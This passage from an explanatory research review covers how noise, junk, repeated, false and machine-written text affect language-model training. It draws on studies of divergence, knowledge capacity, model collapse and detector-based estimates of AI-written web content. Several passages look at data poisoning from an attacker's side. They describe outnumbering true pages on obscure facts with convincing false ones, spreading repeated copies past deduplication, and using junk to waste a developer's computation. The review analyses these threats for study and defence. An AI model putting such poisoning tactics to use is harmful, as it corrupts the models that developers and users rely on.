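In the first experiments, the model had 540 million parameters and 55% of its training tokens were noise. Drawing the noise from only a few distinct tokens made divergence much more likely than drawing it from the full vocabulary of 200,000. Real noise often has a narrow range too. Hash codes, for example, contain only digits and a few letters. Whether the chosen tokens were common or rare in the clean text made almost no difference. Inserting noise between real tokens caused more failures than overwriting them, even though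 insertion preserves all the original text.

Larger models diverged more often, and adding layers increased divergence more than widening them did. A 35-layer model with 2.5 billion parameters diverged in 15% of its runs when 5% of the tokens were noise. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token, were about as sensitive to noise as ordinary dense models.

Like noisy data, an overly high learning rate can make training diverge, but the two affect attention scores differently. These scores determine how strongly the model draws on one token when processing another. Zhang and colleagues found that settings with too high a learning rate became unstable once the largest score exceeded about 4,000, compared with about 1,800 for noisy data. Engineers could use this difference to decide whether to clean the data or lower the learning rate.

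The experiments may overstate the danger to a well-protected training run. To compare noise types and model sizes, the researchers used a learning-rate schedule meant for 15 trillion tokens but stopped training after about 5 billion, so the rate stayed near its peak. Their models also lacked a common safeguard that keeps attention scores from growing too large.

These results are compatible with those of Ru and colleagues, who drew their noise from the whole vocabulary, kept it separate from real text, and trained a 12-layer model, all of which make failure less likely. But the results here show that a small average effect on the loss does not guarantee a stable training run, especially in a deep model.

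### More junk than real text

Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, added far more junk, but kept it in separate documents. They started from a random sample of Common Crawl containing about 670 million tokens. The sample was not clean in the usual sense, because nobody had filtered it. (The paper mainly compares filtered and unfiltered web text, and argues that with enough computation the best filter is none at all.)

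The researchers added two kinds of junk. For the first, they invented 10,000 "words" of three to eight random letters and wrote documents by picking words from this list at random. For the second, they took web pages from outside the sample and shuffled the words within each page. The largest set had eight times as many shuffled tokens as original ones. The researchers trained models of several sizes for various lengths of time and measured the average loss on three collections of more orderly text.

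The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with junk than without it at every amount tested. The gap shrank as the models grew. At 330 million parameters, most of the models trained with shuffled pages overtook the one trained on the original sample alone after about 11 billion training tokens. The exception, trained with eight times as much junk, had not caught up after 100 billion tokens, but its loss was still falling, and Mohri and colleagues expect it to overtake eventually.

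Random strings harmed small models less than shuffled pages did, but they also helped large models less. Mohri and colleagues suggest that shuffled text is more confusing for a small model because it uses the same words as real text. A model large enough to distinguish shuffled text from real text can still learn something from it. For example, a scrambled page about France still contains "Paris" and "France" close together, even if no sentence is intact. In one case, adding random strings equal to 20% of the original sample's size also gave better results than the sample alone. The researchers attribute this either to regularisation (a disturbance that keeps a model from memorising its training data) or to an accidental resemblance between the strings and real text.

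The shuffled pages are not quite irrelevant by the definition used here, because they still contain information about which words tend to appear together. Their text also came from pages that the model would not otherwise have seen. Their benefit therefore does not mean that useless data is harmless.

The alternative to adding new but scrambled text was also poor, because it meant repeating the same pages. Over 11 billion tokens, a model trained only on the original sample goes through it about 16 times. If shuffled pages triple the data, the model makes about five and a half passes through the mixture. A developer with plenty of unused text would have to give some of it up to make room for junk, as in the C4 experiment.

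Mohri and colleagues also looked for the best loss that each dataset could produce, regardless of the computation required. Their results therefore don't rule out an attack meant only to waste a developer's money on extra computation.

The researchers ran the injection experiments only on the small sample and only with dense models. They did not test the effects of training the models to follow instructions after pretraining. Their 330-million and one-billion-parameter models had 18 and 17 layers, about half as many as the model that diverged at 5% noise, so the results provide little evidence about whether very deep models would stay stable.

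### How spare capacity isolates junk

Mohri and colleagues propose that a large model can process junk using parts that do not interfere with those it uses for real text. They prove a version of this for a much simpler model, which multiplies its input by a matrix M to produce its output. The rank of M represents the model's size because it limits how many independent directions the output can take.

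Take two tasks, one for real text and one for junk. Each input consists of two numbers. In a real example, only the first is non-zero, and in a junk example only the second is. The model can therefore always tell which task it faces, which corresponds to the assumption that real and junk text do not overlap. Both numbers have an average square of 1 when they are in use. The correct outputs are

- real text: first number × (1, 0)
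- junk: second number × (0.71, 0.71)

so the two output directions are 45 degrees apart.

A matrix of rank 2 can have any two columns. The model uses (1, 0) as the first and (0.71, 0.71) as the second, and makes no error on either task. Because the real and junk inputs use different columns, the junk has no effect on the real task, even if it makes up most of the data.

In a matrix of rank 1, both columns must be multiples of the same vector, so every output falls on a single line. The model has to choose one line for both tasks. If 20% of the examples are junk, the line that minimises the average squared error lies about 7 degrees from the real direction, towards the junk. The squared error on real examples rises from 0 to 0.015, and on junk it is 0.38. Weighted by their shares, these give a total of

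0.8 × 0.015 + 0.2 × 0.38 ≈ 0.088

With equal amounts of real text and junk, the best line lies halfway between the two directions, and the error on real examples rises to 0.15.

The general theorem gives the unavoidable error for any number of separable tasks. Weighting each task by how often it occurs and combining them gives a matrix whose singular values measure how much each independent direction contributes. A model of rank r can capture the r largest singular values. The squares of the rest add up to the unavoidable error, excluding random noise that no model could predict. In the example, the square of the second singular value is 0.088. This error is zero when the rank is at least the number of tasks.

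The same calculation shows why some kinds of junk need not harm a small model. If the correct outputs for junk were at right angles to those for real text, a rank-1 model trained on 20% junk would learn the real task perfectly and none of the junk. With more than 50% junk, it would learn the junk instead.

Mohri and colleagues also note that ordinary gradient-based training can find the best matrix when the rank is large enough. But the theorem assumes unlimited data and a linear model, so it can't be used to calculate how many parameters a real language model needs to isolate a given amount of junk. It also doesn't account for the resources training requires, and nothing in it corresponds to the divergence that Zhang and colleagues saw in deep networks.

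### Text that the model cannot tell apart

Spare capacity only helps if the input shows which kind of text it is. A model trained partly on shuffled pages has to predict the first token of a document before any input shows whether the page is shuffled, so its prediction must allow for both normal and shuffled text.

Mohri and colleagues tested a 330-million-parameter model whose training data contained two shuffled tokens for every original one. Averaged over whole documents, its loss was lower than that of a model trained on the original sample alone, but this advantage disappeared when they counted only the first token. They do not expect larger models to do better there, since no earlier text shows whether the document is normal or shuffled. In an ideal model, the extra penalty at the first token could be as high as −ln(1/3), or 1.1, if only a third of documents begin normally. Few uses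 of a language model depend on the first token or two, so the practical harm is small.

False statements are a more serious problem because the model may never learn that they are false. Mohri and colleagues give the example "The capital of France is Copenhagen," which differs from a true sentence only in its last word. The training data then contains two different answers for the same input, and even a bigger model can only learn how often each one occurs.

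The paper describes this with a simple formula for a large, well-trained model. The probability of an answer y to a question x is

P(y | x) = S_y / S_all

S_all adds up how similar each training example's input is to x, and S_y is the same sum over only the examples whose answer is y. Suppose 90 pages name Paris as the capital and 10 name Copenhagen, all with a similarity of 1 to the question. The model gives Paris a probability of 90/100, or 90%. Adding a million pages of random strings doesn't change that probability if their similarity to the question is zero. Adding 200 more pages that name Copenhagen lowers the probability of Paris to 90/300, or 30%, and the model answers "Copenhagen".

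The amount of junk therefore matters much less here than what it resembles. Irrelevant text takes up capacity and computation that the model could use for real text, but the developer can increase both. Text that contradicts the real text can change the model's answer. Falsehoods do the most damage when they look like reliable text. If the false pages had an unusual format that never appeared in the user's question, they would resemble the question less, and the model could partly separate them from the reliable pages.

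The Copenhagen example is a prediction from this model and general results on learning. Mohri and colleagues did not train a model on false statements, but they did check how common contradictory text is in Common Crawl. They searched for pages with rare keywords from questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam for language models, and had GPT-5 mini judge whether each page supported or refuted the correct answer.

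| Subject | Supporting pages per question | Refuting pages per question |
|---|---|---|
| World religions | 5.89 | 0.00 |
| Astronomy | 2.03 | 0.14 |
| College biology | 2.67 | 0.17 |
| Medical genetics | 2.80 | 0.23 |

In each subject, supporting pages outnumbered refuting ones by at least 12 to 1. Most pages did neither. This suggests that ordinary web pollution rarely contains enough falsehoods to overturn a correct answer, although the search covered only a few subjects and relied on another language model to classify the pages.

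An attacker could change that balance more easily for obscure facts than for well-known ones. If only a handful of pages support an answer, a few dozen convincing false pages could outnumber them, provided they reached the training corpus. Changing a few chosen answers is targeted poisoning, however, and to lower a model's accuracy in general, the attacker would have to outnumber the true pages on a great many questions, each of which would require more false text.

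## Knowledge and computation lost to useless text

Loss and accuracy on general tasks don't measure how many facts a model has stored. Only a few words in a biography state facts and the rest are ordinary English, so a model can predict most of the text well without knowing anything about the person. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2024) measured stored facts directly and found much greater damage than the experiments with random tokens did. It is the source of the twentyfold reduction that Ru and colleagues cite.

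### Measuring knowledge in bits

Allen-Zhu and Li trained models on biographies of invented people. A program gave each person a name, then picked a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random. It wrote these as sentences such as "Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996", changing the wording and order each time. Because the facts are random, a model can't deduce them and has to store them.

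A choice among n equally likely options contains log₂ n bits of information. The program picked each person's university from 300 options, so that fact contains log₂ 300, or 8.2 bits. All the facts about one person, excluding the name, total 47.6 bits.

The researchers used a model's loss on the words that state the facts to calculate how much of this information it had stored. A model that gives the correct university a probability of 1/300 is only guessing, so it has stored nothing. A model that gives it a probability of 1/2 is one bit short of certainty, so it has stored 7.2 of the 8.2 bits. The knowledge capacity is the total number of bits stored divided by the number of parameters.

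Without junk in the training data, models based on GPT-2 stored about 2 bits per parameter if each fact appeared 1,000 times during training (1,000 "exposures"), and about 1 bit if it appeared 100 times. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could store 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together.

### Junk biographies

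In the junk experiment, useful biographies supplied one-eighth of the training tokens. The other seven-eighths (a poison share α of 87.5%) described people from a separate set of 100 million, and the researchers did not count facts about them as useful knowledge. To give the model 100 exposures to each useful fact, they had to train it eight times as long as in the clean run.

The researchers also tried longer training, junk biographies about a much smaller set of people, and a tag in front of each useful biography. The last column of the table shows capacity for the useful facts as a percentage of the clean run's capacity, calculated from the factors in the paper and rounded.

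| Junk | Exposures per useful fact | Length of training | Capacity for useful facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 1× | 100% |
| 100 million people | 100 | 8× | 5% |
| 100 million people | 300 | 24× | 33% |
| 100 million people | 600 | 48× | 67% |
| 100 million people | 1,000 | 80× | 77% |
| 100 million people, useful text tagged | 100 | 8× | 50% |
| 100 million people, useful text tagged | 300 | 24× | 100% |
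| 1,000 people | 100 | 8× | 100% |

The comparison understates the loss in the long runs, because the clean run had only 100 exposures. With 1,000 exposures and no junk, a model stores about 2 bits per parameter. With the same number of exposures plus junk, it stored roughly 0.8, so even the longest run lost about 60% of the knowledge it could have stored.

Poor tuning is an unlikely explanation, since the researchers tried three to five learning rates for each dataset in the 100-exposure test with junk. But they tested only one share of junk, so the experiment doesn't show how much harm 5% or 20% would do.

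Allen-Zhu and Li describe the damage as slower learning of the useful facts, which fits the recovery with longer training. They consider what the model learned about the junk people negligible, so the junk facts did not simply fill it up. With 50,000 useful people and 100 exposures, the training set contains 5 million useful biographies and about 35 million junk ones. Most of the 100 million junk people never appear, and few appear twice. (The paper gives an average of 0.05 appearances per junk person, which seems to leave out the factor of seven between junk and useful biographies.)

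### Why random facts do more harm than random strings

A model can recognise a page of random tokens almost at once, but a junk biography looks just like a useful one. The program drew the names for both kinds from the same pool of 160 million and wrote the sentences from the same templates. The model can't tell from "Anya Briar Forger was born on" whether Anya will appear 100 times or never again, unless it already remembers her.

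When a junk biography states where a person studied, the model can only guess among 300 universities, so its loss on the answer is about ln 300, or 5.7. Training then shifts the parameters to link that name with that university. This would help if the name came up again, but it probably won't, so the shift achieves nothing and may disturb what the same parameters have stored about people in the useful biographies. Seven out of eight biographies in this training set have this effect.

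Allen-Zhu and Li's other tests fit this explanation, although they did not trace the process inside a model. When the junk described only 1,000 people, each person appeared at least 35,000 times. Their names and facts come to about 65,000 bits, which a model can store in some 33,000 parameters at 2 bits each. Once the model has stored them, its loss on those facts is close to zero, and further repetitions hardly change its parameters. Capacity for the useful facts was the same as without junk, although the run still used eight times as much computation.

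The tag worked for a different reason. It was a single special token at the start of each useful biography, with no explanation of its meaning. Only names that followed the tag appeared repeatedly during training, so the model could distinguish useful from useless text at the first token, as it can with random strings.

### Source tags in ordinary pretraining

Allen-Zhu and Li suggested that developers could use web addresses in the same way, for example by putting "wikipedia.org" in front of every Wikipedia paragraph. The model could then learn on its own which sites are rich in knowledge.

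*Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) describes such a method for real web text. The researchers put each document's source address in front of it, then left the addresses out towards the end of training so that the finished model would work without them. This made pretraining up to 33% faster. They ran each experiment only once, though they expected little variation between runs. They could not explain how the addresses help.

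In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models trained with detailed tags needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test performance of ordinary training on 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference. Web addresses and fine-grained quality scores each helped, but using them together brought no further gain.

Training with tags can also make a model perform worse when the tags are absent. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) tested this on artificial languages with known grammars. Given a short prompt, models trained with tags were worse than models trained without them at inferring the hidden properties of the text. With longer prompts, they inferred these properties equally well and did better on the final tasks.

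All of these gains are much smaller than the tenfold improvement in the biography experiment. Useful and useless web pages usually differ in style and subject, so a model can often tell them apart without a tag. The junk biographies did not differ from the useful ones in these ways, so the tag helped much more. Tags should also help less when both kinds of text come from the same site, since text that an attacker adds to Wikipedia gets the same tag as the rest of Wikipedia.

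### Thresholds below which a model learns almost nothing

Good text can also keep a model from learning facts found elsewhere in its training data. *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition* (Gu, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) mixed invented biographies with FineWeb-Edu, a filtered collection of educational web pages. A 70-million-parameter model learned almost none of 320,000 biographies when they made up between 10% and 25% of the tokens. Above 30%, its accuracy began to climb steadily. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies still had near-zero accuracy when they made up 30% of the tokens, but reached 80% accuracy when they made up 40%.

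Model size had a similar threshold. At a fixed mixture, small models could answer almost no questions about the people correctly, while slightly larger ones answered more than 60% correctly. The researchers saw the same kind of jump when they varied the mixture for models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It also appeared in a simple mathematical task, calculating the slope between two points.

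Longer training did not help below the threshold. With biographies at 20% of the tokens, the 70-million-parameter model's accuracy stayed near zero even after Gu and colleagues trained it for 16 times as long, by which point each person had appeared in its training data roughly 3,000 times.

They explain this as a packing problem. A model has a limited capacity, M, and training rewards it for whatever lowers the average loss most. Let r be the share of biographies in the training data, and p the chance of meeting a particular fact within the biographies. Storing one bit of that fact lowers the average loss by r·p. The alternative is to spend that bit of capacity on web text, where the loss follows C + A/M^a, with constants C, A and a. The fact is worth storing only if

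r·p > (1 − r) · a·A / M^(a+1)

The right-hand side is the improvement from one more bit used for web text. It shrinks as the model grows, because a large model has already learned the most useful patterns. At some size, using the next bit for the invented facts starts to improve the model more. Accuracy jumps at that size because the facts are all equally common, so they all become worth storing at once.

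The lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact is therefore proportional to 1/M^(a+1). The researchers predicted an exponent of 1.283 from the loss on web text, and measured 1.152 using biographies of varying frequency. By the measured figure, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are about 14 times rarer. They also tested published models from the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families on questions about Wikipedia subjects, using page views to estimate how common each fact was. Larger models could generally answer questions about more obscure subjects.

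Gu and colleagues expect the threshold to hold for each fact separately. Because facts in real collections vary widely in frequency and difficulty, a developer may see a gradual decline where the experiment showed a sudden one.

Under this theory, adding pure noise makes facts and ordinary web text rarer by the same proportion, so both sides of the inequality shrink equally and the threshold does not move. Facts that appear only once are also a poor use of capacity, so a fully trained model should ignore them. Useless text does more lasting harm if it is full of patterns the model can learn, because learning them lowers the loss and takes capacity away from rare facts.

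That probably explains why longer training helped against junk biographies but not against web text. The junk facts almost never repeated, so learning the useful facts was always the better use of capacity, and the model only needed more training to do it. FineWeb-Edu continued to contain material that was a better use of that capacity than the useful facts.

A developer can get some facts over the threshold by discarding others, because the remaining facts then appear more often in the same number of tokens. In one experiment with the 410-million-parameter model, accuracy on the full set of biographies was near zero. When the researchers discarded half of the biographies, accuracy rose to 37%, even with the discarded people counted as wrong answers. When they kept 62.5% of the biographies, accuracy was still almost zero.

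Shortening the text has a similar effect. For Wikipedia biographies, adding compact summaries of each person's name, birth date and occupation increased the number of facts learned by up to 20 times. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) also cites recent work in which pruning data made better use of a model's limited memory.

### When repetition does harm

Repetition was harmless in the biography experiment, which seems to contradict an earlier study. Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, trained models on 100 billion tokens each. In the main experiments, 90% of the tokens were unique and the other 10% came from a small set of repeated documents. Repeating 0.1% of the data 100 times reduced an 800-million-parameter model's performance to about that of a model half its size trained without repeated data.

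The researchers offer a rough calculation to explain this. An 800-million-parameter model has a loss of about 2.0, a model half that size has a loss of about 2.2, and text that a model knows by heart has a loss of 0. If the larger model memorises the repeated 10% but becomes as bad as the smaller one on everything else, its average training loss is

0.9 × 2.2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.98

This is slightly below 2.0, so training favours memorisation even though the model gets worse at predicting new text.

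Repeated text does the most damage at a moderate number of repeats, where the model can memorise it but uses much of its capacity to do so. When 5% of the data appears twice, there is too much text, repeated too rarely, for the model to memorise. When 0.01% appears 1,000 times, the model memorises it easily and has plenty of capacity left.

Average loss did not fully reflect this damage. Hernandez and colleagues tested whether models could continue the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter* when they had just read it several times. With only 3% repeated tokens, at the most damaging number of repeats, models did about as well as models a third of their size trained without repeated data. Measured by loss on general text, they matched models that were at most 15% smaller. The repetition also weakened induction heads, the parts of a model that find an earlier occurrence of a phrase and copy what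 followed it.

*Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (Chudnovsky, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026) expresses the harm as lost computation. Repeated documents again made up 10% of the tokens, but each model received an amount of data suited to its size. The largest model, with 344 million parameters, did worst when about 4.5 million tokens appeared roughly 155 times each. Its loss then only matched what a clean run would achieve with 67% of the computation.

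If the repeats had only displaced other text, they should have wasted around 10% of the computation, not 33%. The rest was presumably wasted because memorising the repeats interfered with what the model learned from other text. The 33% figure is uncertain because the researchers converted the model's loss into computation using a curve fitted to just six clean runs. They are more confident that a moderate number of repeats is worst.

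The smallest model, with 34 million parameters, did worst when about 50,000 tokens appeared 1,400 times. Larger models did worst when a larger set of documents was repeated fewer times. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) studied the repetition of whole datasets and likewise found that the penalty grows faster for larger models and smaller datasets, although those models still learned something from the repeated tokens.

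Several differences in design explain why Allen-Zhu and Li saw no harm:

- They repeated facts in constantly changing words, while both repetition studies repeated exact documents. A model can store 1,000 people's facts without memorising any particular text.
- Each junk person appeared tens of thousands of times, far beyond the range in which the other two studies found the most damage.
- They kept the number of exposures to useful facts fixed and trained for longer. The other studies let the repeats replace new text within a fixed budget.
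- They counted stored facts. Their test would not have detected damage to copying or to the prediction of unfamiliar text.

So an attacker gains little by publishing one page ten thousand times. The same number of tokens spread over many pages, with perhaps a hundred copies of each, would do more damage to a model of the size in these experiments if the copies got past deduplication.

### The cost if junk only wastes tokens

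A scaling law, a formula that predicts loss from the size of the model and the amount of data, can be used to estimate the harm from junk that neither teaches the model anything nor interferes with other learning. Hoffmann and colleagues published the best-known one in 2022, called the Chinchilla law after the model they trained with it.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, showed that its original constants fit the data badly. The published values had lost precision through rounding, and the fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 data points from a plot in the original paper and obtained

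L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For a model with 7 billion parameters and 140 billion clean tokens, this gives

L = 1.8172 + 0.1815 + 0.1746 = 2.173

Only useful tokens count towards D, but training takes about 6 floating-point operations per parameter for every token, useful or not.

| Useless share | Useful tokens out of 140 billion | Loss | Total tokens needed to get back to 2.173 | Total computation needed |
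|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 140 billion | 2.173 | 140 billion | 5.9 × 10²¹ FLOP |
| 50% | 70 billion | 2.224 | 280 billion | 1.2 × 10²² FLOP |
| 87.5% | 17.5 billion | 2.372 | 1,120 billion | 4.7 × 10²² FLOP |

When half the training tokens are useless, the loss rises by only 2.3%, but removing that increase takes twice the computation. When 87.5% are useless, the loss rises by 9%, and removing the increase takes eight times the computation. The extra computation in the second case is about 4.1 × 10²² FLOP, or seven more training runs of the original length. These figures assume that the developer has enough new text to complete the longer runs without repeating useful text.

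The uncertainty in the constants makes little difference here. Hoffmann and colleagues' original values give losses of 2.154, 2.213 and 2.375. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the law's main results also hold under three ways of counting the parameters in the original models. The computation needed for recovery doesn't depend on the constants. For a model of fixed size, it is always 1/(1 − α) times the original amount, so a poison share of 5% requires about 5% more computation.

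The random sequences in the C4 experiment described earlier came close to this ideal case, but junk biographies did not. At a poison share of 87.5%, the formula implies that training eight times as long should fully make up for the junk. Allen-Zhu and Li trained for that long, and their models still stored only about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as models trained without junk.

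## Low-quality and machine-written text

The junk biographies did so much harm because a model could not distinguish them from useful ones. Most low-quality web text is easier to recognise, but it is still ordinary language, so models and filters have more trouble separating it from good text than they do with random strings. Researchers have focused mostly on trivial social-media posts and text written by earlier language models.

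### Training on junk posts

"Brain rot" is slang for what too much trivial online content supposedly does to people. In *LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"*, Xing, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested whether something similar happens to language models. They took a million public posts from Twitter (now X) and defined junk in two ways.

Under the engagement definition, a post was junk if it had fewer than 30 tokens and more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes. The comparison posts had more than 100 tokens and no engagement. Under the content definition, a post was junk if the language model GPT-4o-mini classified it that way. The model's instructions listed conspiracy theories, clickbait and showing off about holidays, among other things. The model's labels matched those of three human annotators 76% of the time. Each set of posts contained about 1.22 million tokens.

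The researchers took four finished models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on mixtures of junk and comparison posts. They then briefly instruction-tuned each model, which means training it on example requests and answers. The table shows the scores of Meta's Llama 3 8B, which was the most sensitive of the four overall. "Science" is the percentage of difficult school science questions it answered correctly when asked to reason step by step. "Long text" is its score on finding and combining information in a text of about 4,000 tokens.

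| Share of junk in the posts | Science (junk by engagement) | Long text (junk by engagement) | Science (junk by content) | Long text (junk by content) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No posts at all | 77.2 | 93.9 | 77.2 | 93.9 |
| 0% | 72.1 | 89.7 | 76.6 | 93.8 |
| 20% | 71.2 | 89.7 | 77.6 | 93.4 |
| 50% | 69.3 | 80.0 | 77.3 | 93.0 |
| 80% | 64.1 | 79.0 | 77.6 | 92.9 |
| 100% | 57.2 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 86.2 |

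With short, popular posts, the scores fell further as the share of junk rose. With posts that were junk by content, the scores barely changed until the share reached 100%, so including a fifth of better posts prevented nearly all the damage. On the science questions, the other three models lost less than Llama. Qwen3 4B, the least sensitive, scored 86.4 after training only on short, popular posts, compared with 90.3 after training on the comparison posts. But on long texts, the smallest model, Qwen2.5 0.5B, lost slightly more than Llama, scoring 47.6 after the short, popular posts and 67.8 after the comparison posts.

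After Llama was trained on short, popular posts, about 75% of its wrong answers on the science questions came from giving no reasoning at all. Short posts could plausibly teach a model to answer briefly, but the posts' popularity also had an effect. Junk posts selected by length alone lowered the science score by 10 points relative to the comparison posts, and those selected by popularity alone lowered it by 16.6 points. The researchers don't have a firm explanation for the effect of popularity. The short, popular posts were angrier and more negative than the comparison posts, which may have contributed.

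Some of the damage evidently came from further training itself, which can disturb a finished model even when the text is decent. When Xing and colleagues trained Llama on the same amount of C4, the filtered web corpus, its science score fell to 66.6, about half the 20-point drop caused by the short, popular posts. A random sample of Twitter posts lowered the science score to 66.8, so on this test ordinary posts did no more harm than C4. They did much more harm on long texts, where the model scored 76.4, compared with 90.3 after training on C4.

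The learning rate also had a large effect. The model trained entirely on short, popular posts still scored 87.6 on long texts at a tenth of the usual rate, but 11.6 at ten times the usual rate. At the higher rate, even training on the comparison posts lowered the score to 40.3.

The researchers tried two ways to repair the models, but neither fully worked. One increased the instruction tuning from 5,000 to 50,000 examples, which contained 4.8 times as many tokens as the junk. The other trained the models further on up to 2.4 million tokens of C4, followed by instruction tuning. Increasing the instruction tuning helped more, but the best repaired models remained 17.3 points below the baseline on science questions and 9 points below it on long texts. A longer repair might still work, since 2.4 million tokens is very little text for language-model training.

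These results are weak evidence about pretraining. A model like Llama 3 has already trained on trillions of tokens, and the posts amounted to less than a millionth of that. If they had been scattered through the original training data, they would probably have had no measurable effect, because the surrounding text would have counteracted them. In the experiment, the model trained on them after pretraining, undiluted by the original data. Xing and colleagues describe their junk shares as doses within an update, not as estimates of how much junk the web contains. The finding is more relevant to a developer who regularly updates a finished model on fresh social-media posts. An attacker exploiting this would have to supply most of the text in the update, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus.

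### How model collapse works

A language model trained on web pages written by an earlier model can learn that model's mistakes. Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, called the decline caused by repeating this process "model collapse". In one of their experiments, after nine generations of training on its own output, a model continued a passage about the architecture of church towers with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

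Rare material disappears first. Suppose a collection of 100 documents contains one about a rare disease, and a model learns the frequency of every topic perfectly. It then writes 100 new documents, each with a 1% chance of being about the disease. The chance that none of them is about it is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%

If the first model writes no documents about the disease, a second model trained only on the new documents will have no examples of it and will never write about it. If the first model happens to write two, the second will write about the disease twice as often as it should. The frequency therefore drifts at random from one generation to the next, and if it reaches zero, nothing in the process can bring the topic back. The chance that the topic has disappeared is about 53% after two generations and more than 80% after ten.

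Rare topics can still vanish from a larger collection. With 10,000 documents per generation, a topic that makes up 1% of them appears about 100 times and is very unlikely to vanish in the next generation. A topic that appears only once in 10,000 documents still has a 37% chance of vanishing.

Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare material early collapse. It is hard to notice because it barely changes the score on a test made up mostly of common topics. In late collapse, the model confuses different subjects and its output loses most of its variety. Real models also add errors that the example leaves out, because they can't represent the true distribution exactly and training doesn't find the best parameters.

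### Replacing or accumulating data

The example assumes that each generation's documents replace all earlier ones, but old web pages mostly stay up and Common Crawl keeps its old snapshots. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that model collapse did not occur when synthetic (machine-made) data accumulated alongside the original real data. In the disease example, the original document would stay in the collection, so the topic's frequency could fall but never reach zero.

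A small calculation shows how much difference this makes. Suppose each model only has to estimate an average, such as people's height. The real data has M measurements with variance σ², and each model then generates M new ones with the same variance around its own estimate. If every generation replaces the last, each adds a fresh sampling error of the same size. The expected squared error of the model at generation t is

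t · σ²/M

If the data accumulates, the new error at generation t is averaged with everything collected before, so it enters at only 1/t of its size. The expected squared error is then

(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/t²) · σ²/M

This sum never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. After ten generations, the error is 10 σ²/M with replacement and 1.55 σ²/M with accumulation.

But the accumulated data has not improved accuracy either. The first model, trained only on the real measurements, had an error of σ²/M. The tenth, trained on ten times as much data, has a slightly higher error. Ten times as much real data would have reduced the error to 0.1 σ²/M.

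This helps to make sense of a claim that seems to contradict the optimistic result. According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), even a small proportion of synthetic data can induce collapse. Collapse in this sense can be as mild as a flattened scaling curve, where adding more data stops improving the model. Suppose 1% of real documents mention the rare disease, but a language model that prefers common topics mentions it in only 0.5% of its documents. If 10% of a training set comes from that model, the disease appears in

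0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 0.5% = 0.95%

of the documents, whether there are a million of them or a trillion. Collecting more data in the same proportions removes the random error but not this gap of 0.05 percentage points. The model does not degenerate into nonsense, but its loss on real text levels off above the value it could have reached.

The two camps partly mean different things by "collapse". *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* uses the word for errors that grow without limit from one generation to the next. The claim that a small share of synthetic text causes collapse can hold after a single generation, provided the synthetic text has a consistent bias, its share stays fixed as the dataset grows, and the model can't distinguish it from real text. A model that could distinguish them might learn to predict synthetic text separately, as it can with random strings.

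Several papers examine cases between these extremes:

- *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) compares training only on the previous model's output with training on a mixture of that output and real data, and treats the mixture as the more realistic case.
- *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites a result for a model that trains on the original real data plus output from the latest model only. Collapse is avoidable there if the synthetic proportion is small.
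- *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) asks how much data prevents collapse, and finds that biased estimation speeds it up. Random errors partly cancel over the generations, whereas a bias pushes every model in the same direction.
- *ForTIFAI* (2025) simulates a web that starts out mostly human-written. Each round adds some new human text, but the synthetic share keeps growing.

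The last of these set-ups is probably the closest to what is happening to the web, though people also choose and edit what they publish, which could remove some of the errors before the next model trains on them. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* left this kind of selection for future work.

### How much of the web is machine-written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, made the most thorough estimate so far. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots and concluded that about 24% of pages in the August 2026 snapshot contained text that AI had written or edited. The share grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. The share was 33% for English-only pages and 17% for pages with no English.

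No one can check directly who wrote a page, so all such estimates depend on detectors. These programs make two kinds of error. They flag some human text (the false-positive rate, f) and catch only some machine text (the sensitivity, s). If both rates are known, the true share follows from the share of pages that the detector flags:

true share = (flagged share − f) / (s − f)

The main detector in the study, Open Pangram, flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022, when the web contained almost no machine-written text. On a standard English test set, it caught 72% of fully machine-written texts. At these rates, if the detector flags 10% of pages, the estimated true share of machine-written pages is about 8%. If it flags 30%, the estimate is about 38%. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model based on the same principle, with separate error rates for different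 kinds of page.

The estimate's margin of error, 22.9% to 24.4%, looks too narrow. The main detector, Open Pangram, flagged 28.5% of the old pages that mixed English with another language. In tests on other languages, which used output from 2023-era models, it caught only 36% of machine-written texts. A second detector, Binoculars, was meant to independently check pages containing English, but according to the fitted model, it did little better than chance on them. The estimate therefore depends mainly on Open Pangram. Earlier detectors could be far worse on particular groups of writers. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes a test of seven detectors on 91 English essays by non-native speakers, in which the average false-positive rate was 61.3%.

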